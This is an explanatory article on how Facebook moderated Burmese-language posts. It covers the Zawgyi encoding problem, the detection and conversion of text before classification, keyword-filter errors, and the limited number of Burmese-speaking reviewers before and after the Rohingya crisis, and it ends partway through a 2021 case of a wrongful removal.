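# Facebook's moderation of Burmese: the Zawgyi encoding, the classifiers and the reviewers

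## Facebook in Myanmar and the two encodings of Burmese

Facebook moderates posts in Burmese, Myanmar's main language, by finding and removing those that break its rules, in particular its ban on hate speech. This moderation became an international issue after 2017, when a military campaign drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country while posts calling for their extermination circulated on Facebook. Few of the company's reviewers could read Burmese. Its software also handled the language poorly, partly because most phones in Myanmar stored Burmese text in Zawgyi, an encoding developed in Myanmar that is incompatible with the international standard, Unicode.

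Myanmar came online late and quickly. In 2012 only 1.1 percent of the population used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The following year the government opened the phone market to two foreign operators, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Operators let customers use Facebook without data charges, and it became the only site many people visited, whether for news, messages or video. The government used it to announce the president's resignation in March 2018. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in the country in 2015 and 18 million in 2018. In Oxford Business Group's *U Thant Sin Maung, Minister for Transport and Communications*, the minister put the number of internet users at 20 million, so nearly everyone online was on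 Facebook.

Hatred of Muslims appeared on Facebook before most of these users joined. After riots in Rakhine State killed at least 80 people in June 2012, a Buddhist nationalist group set up a page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang", using a common slur for the Rohingya and other Muslims. In July 2014, a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere and led to riots in Mandalay in which two men died. Researchers and activists warned the company in 2013, 2014 and 2015, some of them in person at its headquarters. The United Nations accused the military of killings, mass rape, arson and ethnic cleansing in the 2017 campaign. The government denied the accusations. As the violence peaked that September, one user called the Rohingya dogs and wrote that their race had to be destroyed. Reuters found the post still online eleven months later.

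Facebook removes a post only after a user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier is a program that engineers train on labelled examples to estimate whether a post breaks a rule. A reported or flagged post then joins a queue, and a reviewer who works for Facebook or a contractor decides whether it stays up. Where Facebook trusts its software enough, an automatic rule can make that decision instead. Former reviewers told Reuters that the queue in Myanmar in 2018 consisted mostly of posts that users had reported.

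Zawgyi hindered both user reports and classifiers. People with Zawgyi phones could not properly read Help Center instructions written in Unicode, and Su's *Update on Myanmar*, a Facebook statement of August 2018, lists such display problems as one reason why users in Myanmar reported so little. Classifiers had difficulty with Zawgyi because of the way computers store text.

### Script, font, encoding and code point

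A script is a set of written signs, such as the Latin alphabet or the Myanmar script, which is used to write Burmese and several other languages. Computers store text as numbers, and the number for each letter or mark is its code point, written like U+1019. An encoding is the rule for which code points, in which order, represent a given written text. A font supplies the shapes that appear on the screen. As long as everyone follows the same encoding, a reader can change the font without changing the text.

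Unicode, the encoding most of the world uses, has covered the Myanmar script since 1999, mainly in the range U+1000 to U+109F. Zawgyi is a font that people install like any other, but it puts its shapes at code points in that range where Unicode has different characters. Zawgyi is therefore an encoding as well as a font, and text typed for it is readable only in that font.

Mg Sun's *Migration(s) & Challenges* (2016) illustrates the effect with English letters. If a second font draws a B at the code for A, a C at the code for B and an A at the code for C, a stored "ABOUT TO CHANGE" appears on the screen as "BCOUT TO AHBNGE". The stored numbers stay the same and contain no record of which font the writer used. Since both encodings use the same range of numbers, no font can display both correctly, as the Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar Encoding in Unicode* points out.

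### The word "Myanmar" in both encodings

*Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a talk on Google's handling of Zawgyi, includes two links to a search for the country's name, one in each encoding. The first six code points in each link spell "Myanmar".

| Position | Unicode | Sign | Zawgyi | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1019 | letter ma | U+103B | ra medial |
| 2 | U+103C | ra medial | U+1019 | letter ma |
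| 3 | U+1014 | letter na | U+1014 | letter na |
| 4 | U+103A | asat | U+1039 | asat |
| 5 | U+1019 | letter ma | U+1019 | letter ma |
| 6 | U+102C | vowel aa | U+102C | vowel aa |

On phones with the matching font the two words look alike. As stored text they agree in only three of six positions.

The two encodings differ partly in the order of their codes. The ra medial is a line that starts to the left of its consonant and wraps around it. Zawgyi puts it before the consonant, as it appears on the page. Unicode puts it after the consonant, in an order fixed for every syllable, and the software draws it in the right place. The encodings also use the same codes for different signs. U+103B is the ra medial in Zawgyi but the ya medial in Unicode. U+1039 is the asat in Zawgyi, a mark that removes a consonant's vowel, but in Unicode it is the virama, which makes the software stack the next consonant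 underneath. A Unicode phone given the Zawgyi version will therefore show a stray ya medial, usually on a dotted circle, then a ma, then a na with the second ma below it.

A person reading text displayed in the wrong encoding sees at once that something is wrong, but a program searching for a word's Unicode sequence finds no match in a Zawgyi post, however often the word occurs there. Carr and colleagues reported that in mid-2017 a Google search for Myanmar typed in Unicode returned 3 million results, while one typed in Zawgyi returned 100,000. A list of slurs in one encoding would likewise miss posts in the other, except for words with the same code points in both. Classifiers have a related problem because they learn from patterns in stored text, and examples in one encoding are a poor guide to the other. Facebook eventually addressed this by detecting Zawgyi and converting it to Unicode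 before running its classifiers.

Even within Zawgyi, the same word can be stored in several ways. Zawgyi has as many as eight codes for the ra medial, and the typist has to pick one, whereas Unicode has a single code and the software adjusts its shape to the consonant. A Zawgyi vowel sign can also be typed before or after its consonant, which Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* compares to an English in which CAT and CTA read the same. In *Battle of the fonts* (March 2016), Hotchkiss took "myo", a single syllable built from five elements, and counted six Zawgyi sequences that look correct on the screen, with more that look odd but remain legible, where Unicode allows only one. A word of two such syllables would have 36 Zawgyi spellings that look correct, and a filter that matched exact text would need all of them.

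Google's example, a search for the longer phrase "country of Myanmar", contains a case of this. The Zawgyi version encodes the letter na as U+1014 in the first word and as U+108F in the second, where the letter needs a shorter tail to leave room for a vowel sign below.

All these extra shapes take up code points. Carr and colleagues count 80 that Burmese needs in Unicode, while Zawgyi uses all 160 in the main Myanmar range, including those that Unicode assigns to Shan, Mon, Karen and other languages of the country. For example, U+108F is a short-tailed na in Zawgyi but a Rumai Palaung tone mark in Unicode. A Zawgyi phone shows pieces of Burmese in place of these languages' letters, so its owner cannot write the languages or read them properly. The Shan, Karen and Mon together number about 6.5 million people, according to the Google talk. For a time, Google's search engine also garbled documents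 in Mon and Shan, because its hand-written rules treated anything outside the Burmese part of the range as Zawgyi.

### How Zawgyi spread

Zawgyi descends from a workaround for early versions of Windows, which could not reshape a sign to suit its neighbours, as the Myanmar script requires. Ngwe Tun, who made an early font called Myazedi, gave each variant shape its own code point, a solution he regarded as temporary. But Myazedi cost $100 for a user and $1,000 for a developer, far more than most companies in Myanmar could pay in 2002. The first Zawgyi font was free. Hotchkiss writes that it resembled Myazedi so closely that it still contained some of Ngwe Tun's copyright messages. His company threatened to sue, and Zawgyi's makers altered the font to make copying harder to prove, which moved it further from Unicode.

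Zawgyi's developer, Ye Myat Thu, told Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* that when the font came out in 2006, Unicode could not yet support the medial signs for ya, ra, wa and ha. Watkins (2016), in *Why we should stop Zawgyi in its tracks*, partly supports this, noting that the first Unicode font for Burmese had problems because it had to derive these signs from the full letters. Unicode's main Myanmar range held only 78 characters until 2008, when a new version doubled it to 156. Watkins dates Zawgyi's release to 2007 rather than 2006, but either date is before that expansion.

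Zawgyi spread as the monk-led protests of 2007 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008 sent people online for news in Burmese. A leading news portal used the font and offered it for download, and a popular blogger published instructions for writing with it. According to Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019), Windows came without Burmese support under international sanctions, and installing Zawgyi by hand was the easiest fix. By 2011, when Windows and Apple's computers fully supported Unicode Burmese, most people already typed in Zawgyi.

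The phone boom made Zawgyi the dominant encoding. Android had no Burmese support before version 4.4, so phones usually came with Zawgyi, and shops installed it on those that did not. Some manufacturers kept replacing Android's Unicode font after that version; Dimagi's *Myanmar*, a guide for software developers, lists a Samsung phone with Android 4.4.4 that had Zawgyi. Most phones do not let their owners change the system font, so whoever set up the phone in effect chose the encoding. There was also little reason to switch, because a person who moved to Unicode could no longer read messages from friends who still used Zawgyi, and a news site that moved risked losing readers.

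By 2018 Zawgyi was close to universal. According to Su, over 90 percent of phones in Myanmar used it. Google's figures cover what people typed. In mid-2017 its detector rated 78.7 percent of incoming queries as strongly Zawgyi, 0.9 percent as strongly Unicode and 20.5 percent as uncertain. Google's converter left most of the uncertain queries unchanged, so the encoding made no difference to them. Of the queries rated strongly as one or the other, about 99 percent were Zawgyi. Neither figure is a count of Facebook posts, but Hotchkiss had written in 2016 that a Burmese post on Facebook would almost certainly be in Zawgyi.

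### The switch of October 2019

Volunteers had tried to move the country to Unicode before. According to Mg Sun, their 2015 attempt increased the number of Unicode users from a few hundred to a few thousand. Mg Sun concluded that the next attempt would have to come from the top.

Myanmar's government made the switch from Zawgyi to Unicode part of its plan for electronic public services and set the date for 1 October 2019. The Myanmar Computer Federation, an industry body, ran the public campaign under the guidance of the Ministry of Transport and Communications, with the Ministry of Information taking part, as the Myanmar Digital Newspaper reported. Sources disagree on when Unicode became the national standard. Xinhua's *Myanmar launches nationwide migration of Unicode standard* (2019) gives 21 February, while the state outlet Myanmar Digital News (2019) gives 21 September. At the launch,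 Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's de facto leader, argued for the switch with the example of a bank whose Unicode system could not properly read a transfer order typed in Zawgyi.

From 1 October the law required government offices, telecoms companies, banks and media to use Unicode in all electronic communication, according to Inquirer Technology's *Code War* (2019). The federation's vice-president said that government departments had completed the move by April. But when the information ministry e-mailed media companies on 6 September to tell them to publish in Unicode, the e-mail that Frontier Myanmar received was in Zawgyi. The transport and communications ministry told phone importers and resellers to bring in only Unicode phones, Coconuts' *Move aside, Zawgyi, Unicode is in town* reported. Three of the mobile operators, Ooredoo, MPT and Telenor, announced that they would use only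 Unicode and published guides for their customers. Facebook had already stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users, and it now added autoconversion, which changes text between the two encodings to suit the reader's phone.

A street vendor in Yangon told the reporter for Inquirer Technology that she did not want to switch to Unicode and did not know how. An estimated 10 to 15 percent of phones, mostly older ones, were not advanced enough to convert, and many cheap, illegally imported phones came with Zawgyi installed, so the switch was hardest for people who could not afford a new phone. Others dreaded learning a new keyboard. Watkins had argued that they should not have to, since software could accept the familiar typing order and store the result as Unicode. But a month into the switch, people still reported typing problems, and most popular apps in Myanmar still supported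 only Zawgyi. Ye Myat Thu predicted that people would stay with what they could read, and asked what would happen to the years of Zawgyi text already on Facebook and Google.

The best count from after the switch supports his prediction for the short run. On 31 October 2019, the developer of Bagan Keyboard, an Android app with more than 10 million users, found that 8.5 million of them used Zawgyi and more than one million used Unicode, which he gave as 85 and 15 percent. The developer expected the change to take at least two years, according to the Myanmar Times' *Myanmar switch to Unicode to take two years* (2019).

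Evidence from later years is thinner and gives no percentages. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) still describes Zawgyi as the most widely used Burmese font, but gives no count. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a large multilingual collection of web text, reports that a large fraction of the material in Myanmar script was in Zawgyi. The researchers converted every document that a detector rated more likely than not to be in Zawgyi. Such a collection includes pages from before the switch, so it is a poor measure of what people were typing by 2023. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) places the division between Zawgyi and Unicode users in the recent past and credits Google's conversion library and Facebook's autoconversion with helping to end it. Some Burmese text online is still in Zawgyi, so software for the language has to convert its input to one encoding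 before processing it.

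## Automated detection of hate speech in Burmese

In May 2017 Facebook started removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur for Muslims. Users in Myanmar soon found that it was also removing posts about chairs ("kalar htaing") and chickpeas or split peas ("kalar pae"). The words for camel and curtain also begin with "kalar". Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* reproduces several of the removed posts. In one, the writer wanted to sit on a chair, eat split pea curry and watch an Indian film, and was testing whether Facebook would delete the post. Another asked whether a doctor cures people. "Ku" means cure and "la" marks a question, and together they look the same as the slur. Dozens of users reported temporary bans, according to AFP's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

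These false positives, permitted posts that Facebook wrongly treated as breaking its rules, are typical of substring matching, in which a program looks for a sequence of characters anywhere in a text. An English filter that looks for "ass" this way also finds it in "class" and "grass", unless it requires a space or punctuation mark on either side. Burmese has no regular spaces between words, although modern writers often put them between phrases, so a filter needs another program to divide the text into words first. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* points out that there is no settled definition of a Burmese word. With a good dictionary, the dividing program could recognise "kalar htaing" as one longer word. The question about the doctor is harder, because both ways of dividing it produce real words and only the rest of the sentence shows which the writer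 meant.

Facebook barred the writer Aung Kaung Myat from posting for 24 hours after he told his friends that it was banning the word "kalar". He had used the slur only to discuss it, so dividing the text correctly would not have helped him. In *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017), a Facebook policy executive, explained that the company meant to remove "kalar" only where people used it to attack a person or group. A list of words cannot make that distinction, and it is also easy to evade. Global Voices quotes a user who typed "@#" in the middle of the slur, a spelling that an exact match would miss.

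Zawgyi does not explain the removal of posts mentioning chairs. The slur, ကုလား, consists of the code points U+1000, U+102F, U+101C, U+102C and U+1038. Unicode's published rules for converting Zawgyi to Unicode, *Zawgyi_my.txt*, do not change or reorder any of them, so the word is the same in both encodings. Zawgyi does have a second code point for the vowel u, U+1033. A filter that did not convert it would miss the slur in that spelling, but this would not cause the filter to remove posts mentioning chairs.

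Allan blamed the errors on the difficulty of understanding context, but did not say whether software or reviewers had made the decisions. Many users assumed it was software. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020), a policy brief on Myanmar, also treats the removals as a likely case of crude keyword detection. The post about the doctor supports this, since hardly anyone who reads Burmese would take it for an attack. But a reviewer who could not read Burmese and only compared posts with a list of slurs might have made the same mistake.

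### Detecting and converting Zawgyi

The encoding did matter for most other words. In August 2018 a Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script, which made slurs and other hate speech hard to identify. Facebook described its solution in an engineering post of 26 September 2019. Since around late 2018, software had estimated the encoding of each post and converted Zawgyi to Unicode before the classifiers ran.

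The detection method came from Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2017), a free software library. It replaced a library based on regular expressions, handwritten patterns that a program looks for in text. Such rules tend to mistake Shan and Mon for Zawgyi, as had happened in Google's search engine. Carr and colleagues add that handwritten rules give only a yes or no, which works poorly for text that mixes encodings.

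Google's detector instead learns from examples how often one code point follows another in each encoding. This is a Markov model, meaning that it considers only the step from one character to the next. Each step, or transition, contributes a number:

log(probability of the transition in Unicode text) − log(probability of the transition in Zawgyi text)

The detector adds up these numbers, including those for the transitions from the start of the text to its first character and from its last character to the end. A positive total indicates Unicode and a negative one indicates Zawgyi. The probability that the text is Zawgyi is 1/(1 + e^total), so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and −3 gives about 0.95. For example, the Zawgyi spelling of "Myanmar" begins with U+103B, a medial in both encodings. Correct Unicode text never begins with a medial, so the first transition alone is strong evidence of Zawgyi.

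Google's engineers also tried a neural network and a model based on pairs of code points, but chose the Markov model. They trained it on several megabytes of web pages in Burmese, in both encodings, and in Shan, Mon, Karen and Pali. The training data therefore included genuine Unicode text with the other languages' codes, which the handwritten rules had not taken into account.

The encoding of short comments remains difficult to detect because they contain few transitions. Suppose that each transition in a comment is one and a half times as common in Zawgyi as in Unicode. A comment of three characters has four transitions, so the odds that it is Zawgyi are about five to one, a probability of 0.84. With twenty such transitions, the odds exceed 3,000 to one. Some short texts, including "kalar" on its own, are identical in both encodings, and the detector may return any value for them. This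 does no harm, because conversion leaves them unchanged. For about 3 percent of queries, Google's search engine could not tell which encoding was used and conversion would change the text. It could search for both versions of these queries. Facebook could in principle run its classifier on both versions of an uncertain comment, but its engineers do not describe doing this.

Users of the detector have to choose the probability at which conversion starts. For automatic conversion, Google recommends a threshold of about 0.95, at which the detector wrongly flags less than 1 percent of Unicode texts. At 0.05, it misses less than 1 percent of Zawgyi texts, but more Unicode is converted by mistake. Such a mistake can change a word, for example by turning a ya medial into a ra medial. Google advises a higher threshold where most text is Unicode, so a setting that suited Myanmar in 2018 would have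 needed to be raised as people switched to Unicode.

Facebook trained its own model rather than use Google's trained model as it was. It used public Facebook posts whose encoding it already knew, because people write with more slang, abbreviations and typing errors there than on web pages. It also had to handle posts in which publishers included the same text in both Zawgyi and Unicode. A detector that assigns a single encoding to such a post will leave one half in the wrong encoding.

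Myanmar Tools converts text using the Unicode rules mentioned above. The rules first replace individual codes, so that all eight Zawgyi codes for the ra medial become the single Unicode one, and then put the codes in Unicode order. They also delete repeated vowel signs and correct some common substitutions, such as a Burmese zero in place of the letter wa, which has the same shape. Conversion thus removes much of the spelling variation within Zawgyi. It also allows engineers to train one classifier on examples from both encodings, which helps in a language with few examples.

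The engineering post contains no figures on how much this improved the classifiers. Facebook's proactive rate in Myanmar, the share of removed hate speech that it found before any user reported it, had already risen from 13 to 52 percent by the second quarter of 2018, according to Su. The conversion was not yet in place then, so other changes must account for the rise.

### Autoconversion for readers

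The same detector and converter let Facebook show each reader a legible version of a post, but Facebook also had to know which encoding the reader's phone displayed. The app determined this by creating a short string on the phone and measuring its width. Given the sequence na, U+1039, ma, for example, a Unicode phone stacks the ma under the na, while a Zawgyi phone draws the two letters side by side, which makes the string wider. The app then included the result in its requests to Facebook's servers, which converted any Burmese text whose encoding did not match the phone's.

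Facebook announced this autoconversion in September 2019, days before the national switch to Unicode. Adding it to the service was laborious because Burmese text appeared in names, comments, video subtitles and private messages, and no single part of the system handled all of it. Converting text every time someone opened it would have taken too much computing. Notifications were another problem because the server sends them without a request from the phone, so it cannot check the phone's encoding at that moment.

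Facebook has apparently stopped automatically converting text between Zawgyi and Unicode. In a 29 July update to an online petition, Saw Aung Myin (2025) wrote that autoconversion on Facebook and Messenger, whose end was announced in June, was now disabled. The update directs readers to instructions for changing their phones to Unicode. Without autoconversion, Unicode posts would appear garbled on phones that still use Zawgyi, as would old Zawgyi posts on all other phones. The update does not mention the separate process of converting text before classification.

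### Data, slang and images

Even with perfectly converted text, a classifier needs labelled examples of hate speech. Few were available from Myanmar, partly because users reported so little. For *Facebook reveals AI weaknesses on hate speech*, published in Frontier Myanmar in 2018, Milko and Hammond interviewed two Facebook managers. One of them, Su, said that much hateful content in the country went unreported or was reported under the wrong category. Messenger had no reporting function until the month of the interviews. Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for enforcement, said that artificial intelligence was not yet good enough to judge hate speech, which depends heavily on context. This was a problem in every language, but Facebook also lacked people who could label Burmese examples for its software.

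Slang changes faster than training data can be updated. Facebook said in September 2020 that it used software to find new words and phrases associated with hate speech in Myanmar, and that it constantly revised a list of prohibited terms. Such a list helps against known slurs, but much hate speech does not depend on a particular word. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers 232 Facebook posts, collected between August 2025 and July 2026, that researchers judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, but 61 percent accused a whole group of being criminals, terrorists or a threat, and 22 percent relied on invented events or material taken out of context. Almost two thirds combined several forms of abuse.

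Only 1 percent of the posts incited imminent violence. The true share is higher, because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts at once and excluded them from the sample, though they write that including them would not have changed the order of the categories. Slurs may be overrepresented because the researchers found some posts through keyword searches. Even so, a classifier that mainly recognises threats would miss most of this material. To identify an invented crime, for instance, it would need information about what had happened as well as the post's claim.

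Pictures and speech pose a difficulty unrelated to Zawgyi. Milko and Hammond describe a cartoon with over 1,000 likes that called the Rohingya fleas. Words drawn into an image have no code points, so another program has to recognise the letters before a text classifier can assess them. In other posts, the meaning depends on the image and caption together. Htaike Htaike Aung, an internet policy advocate, told the Associated Press about a photo of a pile of bamboo sticks with a caption urging people to prepare for a coming riot among Muslims. She considered it a call to violence, but after a user reported it, Facebook found no violation and left it up.

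### The classifiers in use

The best-known error of Facebook's Burmese software came from a translation feature. In 2018 Reuters found a post that called for killing every "kalar" in Myanmar, which Facebook translated into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, and within weeks it withdrew Burmese translation (*Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*, The Star, 2018). The mistranslation is therefore poor evidence about the classifiers. It mattered more to English-speaking readers, who could not rely on the translation to recognise a threat.

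Better evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. According to AP's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021), engineers had taught the company's automated systems Burmese slang for Muslims and Rohingya. But in May 2020 an employee wrote that an available text classifier for hate speech was not being used or maintained. Three months later, Frankel (2020) stated in *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar's 2020 Election* that Facebook used AI to identify hate speech in 45 languages, including Burmese.

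Both statements can be true if Facebook had more than one system. The neglected classifier may have been an older model that a newer one had replaced, or one that a team had built but never deployed. Facebook could also have started using it between May and August. But Frankel attributes nearly all of the hate speech removals in Myanmar from April to June to proactive detection, and the employee's note dates from the middle of that period. Facebook was therefore probably already using some other form of detection, though this may have included word lists and staff searches. Rio, writing in June 2020, also reports that Facebook had introduced Burmese classifiers since 2018. She calls their accuracy "widely inadequate" and writes that they regularly led to undue penalties for users. Frankel's statement is evidence that Facebook's software covered Burmese, but not of how well it worked.

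Before the November 2020 election, Facebook also began to demote posts that its software rated as likely hate speech, so that fewer people saw them until the company decided whether they broke the rules. It extended such measures after the military coup of February 2021. Demotion makes uncertain predictions more useful, because a permitted post demoted by mistake loses some of its audience but isn't deleted.

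Another form of demotion applied to people who repeatedly broke the rules. In a test that AP found in the leaked documents, this worked well in Ethiopia but poorly in Myanmar, and the engineers did not know why. One explanation may be that a penalty attached to an account often missed the person behind it. According to Rio, having two accounts is normal in Myanmar, and many people share an account or create a new one whenever they are logged out. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. In September 2020, Facebook announced that it would improve this kind of demotion for the Myanmar election, but it would not tell AP whether it had solved the problem.

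In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations. Meta had previously presented wider automation as progress, including in Myanmar, but now gave more weight to avoiding mistaken removals. That would be welcome to people whose posts about chairs had been removed by mistake. But most of the posts that Human Rights Myanmar collected contained no explicit call for violence, so under the narrower focus Meta may act on many such posts only if users report them.

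### Research on Burmese classifiers

Academic work on detecting hate speech in Burmese has had little data to draw on. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* describes a set of 226 Burmese hate speech posts from Facebook, compiled with eight native speakers living in Myanmar in the months before the 2020 election. The researchers wanted people who knew the politics as well as the language, since a translator may recognise a word without knowing whom it currently insults. The speakers attended a 90-minute training session and received guidelines in Burmese and English, with a definition of hate speech adapted to the country. The researchers then trained both older statistical models and neural networks on the posts.

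*Enhancing Hate Speech Classification in Myanmar Language through Lexicon-Based Filtering* (2024) describes a different design, which relies on a dictionary of hateful expressions. The researchers compiled the dictionary from Facebook posts they had labelled by hand, used it to extract short passages from long sentences, and trained fastText, a simple and fast text classifier, on the passages. This worked better than training on whole sentences, and the best version classified 77.1 percent of examples correctly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the examples was hate speech. If 77 percent were harmless, a program that approved everything would do about as well, but its recall, the share of all hate speech that it finds, would be zero. A dictionary also works only for expressions that its compilers have already seen.

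Bengali, a neighbouring language, has far more hate-speech data than Burmese, although researchers also class it as low-resource, meaning that it has little data and software for language processing. *BengaliSent140* (Islam, Roy and Hamid, 2026) combines seven existing datasets into one of 139,792 texts, of which 68,548 are labelled "hate", about 300 times as many as in the Burmese set of 2020. The seven sources had used different labels, which the researchers reduced to "hate" and "not hate", so the collection is not fully uniform. They could build it because other teams had made their data available. The Burmese posts came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, whose terms did not allow researchers to share them.

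## The people who reviewed Burmese posts

Facebook's classifiers learned from the decisions of its Burmese-speaking reviewers, but for years the company had hardly any. In 2014 the only one was a contractor in Dublin, according to messages from Facebook employees cited by Reuters. A second started in early 2015. When Myanmar's government began reporting posts to Facebook after the Mandalay riots, its consultant found that the company could not deal with Burmese text and that the government had to translate the posts into English.

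### How many reviewers there were

Dividing the number of users by the number of reviewers gives a rough idea of how thinly the reviewers were spread.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 1 | probably under 1 million | probably under 1 million |
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
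| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | about 202,000 |
| Before the November 2020 election | over 120 | about 27.5 million | under 230,000 |
| November 2021 | over 100 | 28.7 million | under 287,000 |

The 2014 user figure is an estimate from FRONTLINE's *David Madden* (2018), an interview with the founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon. The 60 reviewers in June 2018 worked for the contractor Accenture. A former employee told Reuters that Facebook had three more Burmese speakers in Dublin in April 2018. Including them would barely change the ratio.

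The figure of 99 reviewers comes from a company statement, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018). In an interview with Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, in *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, Rio compared that figure with Facebook's 20 million users in Myanmar and said the global average was one reviewer for every 115,000 users. Facebook would have needed about 174 reviewers for Myanmar to match that average.

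Before the 2020 election, a spokesperson said the Burmese moderation team had over 120 people, Li reported in *Is Myanmar prepared to combat hoaxes on Facebook for the upcoming election?* A year later, Facebook told the Associated Press that it had "over 100 Burmese speakers" but declined to give the exact number, according to the report carried by CBS News. The team may not have shrunk, since "over 100" could also describe a team of 120. But unless it had grown to more than 140, each reviewer had more users to cover than in November 2018. Facebook does not appear to have published a figure since. When Human Rights Myanmar tested Facebook's reporting system in 2025 and 2026, it could not tell whether people or software had made the decisions.

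In late 2018 Facebook said that it reviewed Burmese posts around the clock. If each of the 99 reviewers worked 40 hours of the 168-hour week, about 24 were on duty at any one time on average, without allowing for holidays and illness. Working the same hours, the four reviewers of 2015 could have covered only 160 hours a week, even one at a time.

### The work in Kuala Lumpur

Accenture's operation, code-named Project Honey Badger, began in Manila, where the people who reviewed posts from Myanmar at first spoke English but no Burmese. One told Reuters that when they could not understand a possible case of hate speech, they said so and left the problem to Facebook. By 2016 the project had moved to Kuala Lumpur, where Accenture expected to recruit Burmese speakers more easily. Reviewers there earned around $850 to $1,000 a month, typically on one-year contracts and often through temporary staffing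 agencies. They had to agree not to reveal that they worked for Facebook. Facebook replied that its contractors paid their employees well, and Accenture said the confidentiality was mainly for the safety and privacy of its staff.

Former reviewers of Southeast Asian content told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, though this figure may not fit the Burmese team exactly. Over eight hours, that leaves less than half a minute for each item, and reviewers had to make some decisions within a few seconds. Facebook answered that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. Reuters understood that the daily number had fallen by August 2018. A reviewer may be able to recognise a slur in half a minute, but can hardly find out in that time whether a crime described in a post really happened.

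Reviewers learned to leave a post up when in doubt. A Facebook official said that native speakers could take local slurs into account, but former reviewers complained that there was no consistent rule for when they could make exceptions. Reviewers did not search for hate speech themselves. Most of their queue came from user reports, so they were unlikely to see a post that nobody had reported.

### Why few users reported posts

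At first Facebook's rules and menus, including the menus for reporting a post, were in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. In July 2014 the company's regional policy director promised a Burmese translation of the rules, but by March 2015 it still wasn't available, according to FRONTLINE. Facebook later introduced a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators. But Zawgyi phones garbled the help pages written in Unicode, and in November 2018 Warofka still named Zawgyi as an obstacle to reporting.

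Even people who found the right menu could report the wrong part of a post. One activist reported a post with a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State that called the aid worker a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints from activists, an employee explained that the report covered only the photo and not the comment above it. By then users had shared the post at least 229 times.

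Messenger still had no reporting function in September 2017, when two chain messages spread through it across Myanmar. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were planning a jihad on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhist nationalists on the same day. Zuckerberg later credited Facebook's systems with detecting them. He apologised after Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and e-mailed the company, three days after the messages began to circulate. They counted at least three resulting violent incidents. They also pointed out that users could not mark a report as urgent and that, as far as they knew, Facebook had no Burmese-speaking staff they could contact directly.

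People who did report posts had little reason to continue. In 2022 Amnesty International interviewed six Rohingya refugees who had reported posts before and during the violence of 2017. Facebook had either ignored their reports or replied that the posts broke no rules. One said he had sent more than 100 reports since 2014 without result. In June 2017 Facebook staff told Rio, who then worked at Phandeeyar, that handling a report took six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that some reports got no answer and that most answers took more than 48 hours. Many arrived within minutes of the 48-hour mark, which she took to be an internal deadline.

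The low number of reports also kept the reviewers' queue short, so a small team could look more adequate than it was. By 2020 Facebook claimed to respond to reports within 24 hours, and a local observer told Li that more people were using the reporting function than before the previous election. But Rio found that year that flaws in how Facebook sorted reports were causing widespread errors. These errors mattered most for speakers of Myanmar's minority languages, because Facebook had no classifiers for those languages and depended on user reports to find hate speech in them.

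### Reviewers outside the country

Local groups also doubted that the reviewers knew enough about Myanmar. In 2018 Facebook had no employees there. Rio points out that jobs with CPL, a Facebook contractor, required permission to work in Ireland, which favoured members of the diaspora. Many of them had left Myanmar under military rule, before Facebook became popular, and might not know more recent insults. Facebook's advertisement for another job, "Myanmar Market Specialist", described Burmese as "ideal" rather than essential.

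The argument about work permits applies to Ireland, but most of the known reviewers in mid-2018 were in Kuala Lumpur, and some of them may have left Myanmar more recently. Facebook told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that its reviewers came from many backgrounds and received vigorous training. But Rio saw more moderation errors in the third quarter of 2018, while the company was hiring quickly. That October, Facebook blocked the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency's page for nearly ten hours after it posted news photos of a rally with Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned. The agency's founder blamed software. A Facebook spokesperson said that software only found possible violations and that people looked at the reported content.

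### The "Myanmar bot" case

In April 2021, two months after the military coup, a user in Myanmar posted ideas for cutting off the new regime's money. One was to give tax revenue to a committee of legislators who opposed the coup. The post received about 500,000 views and 6,000 shares, and no user reported it. Facebook removed it the next day as hate speech against Chinese people.

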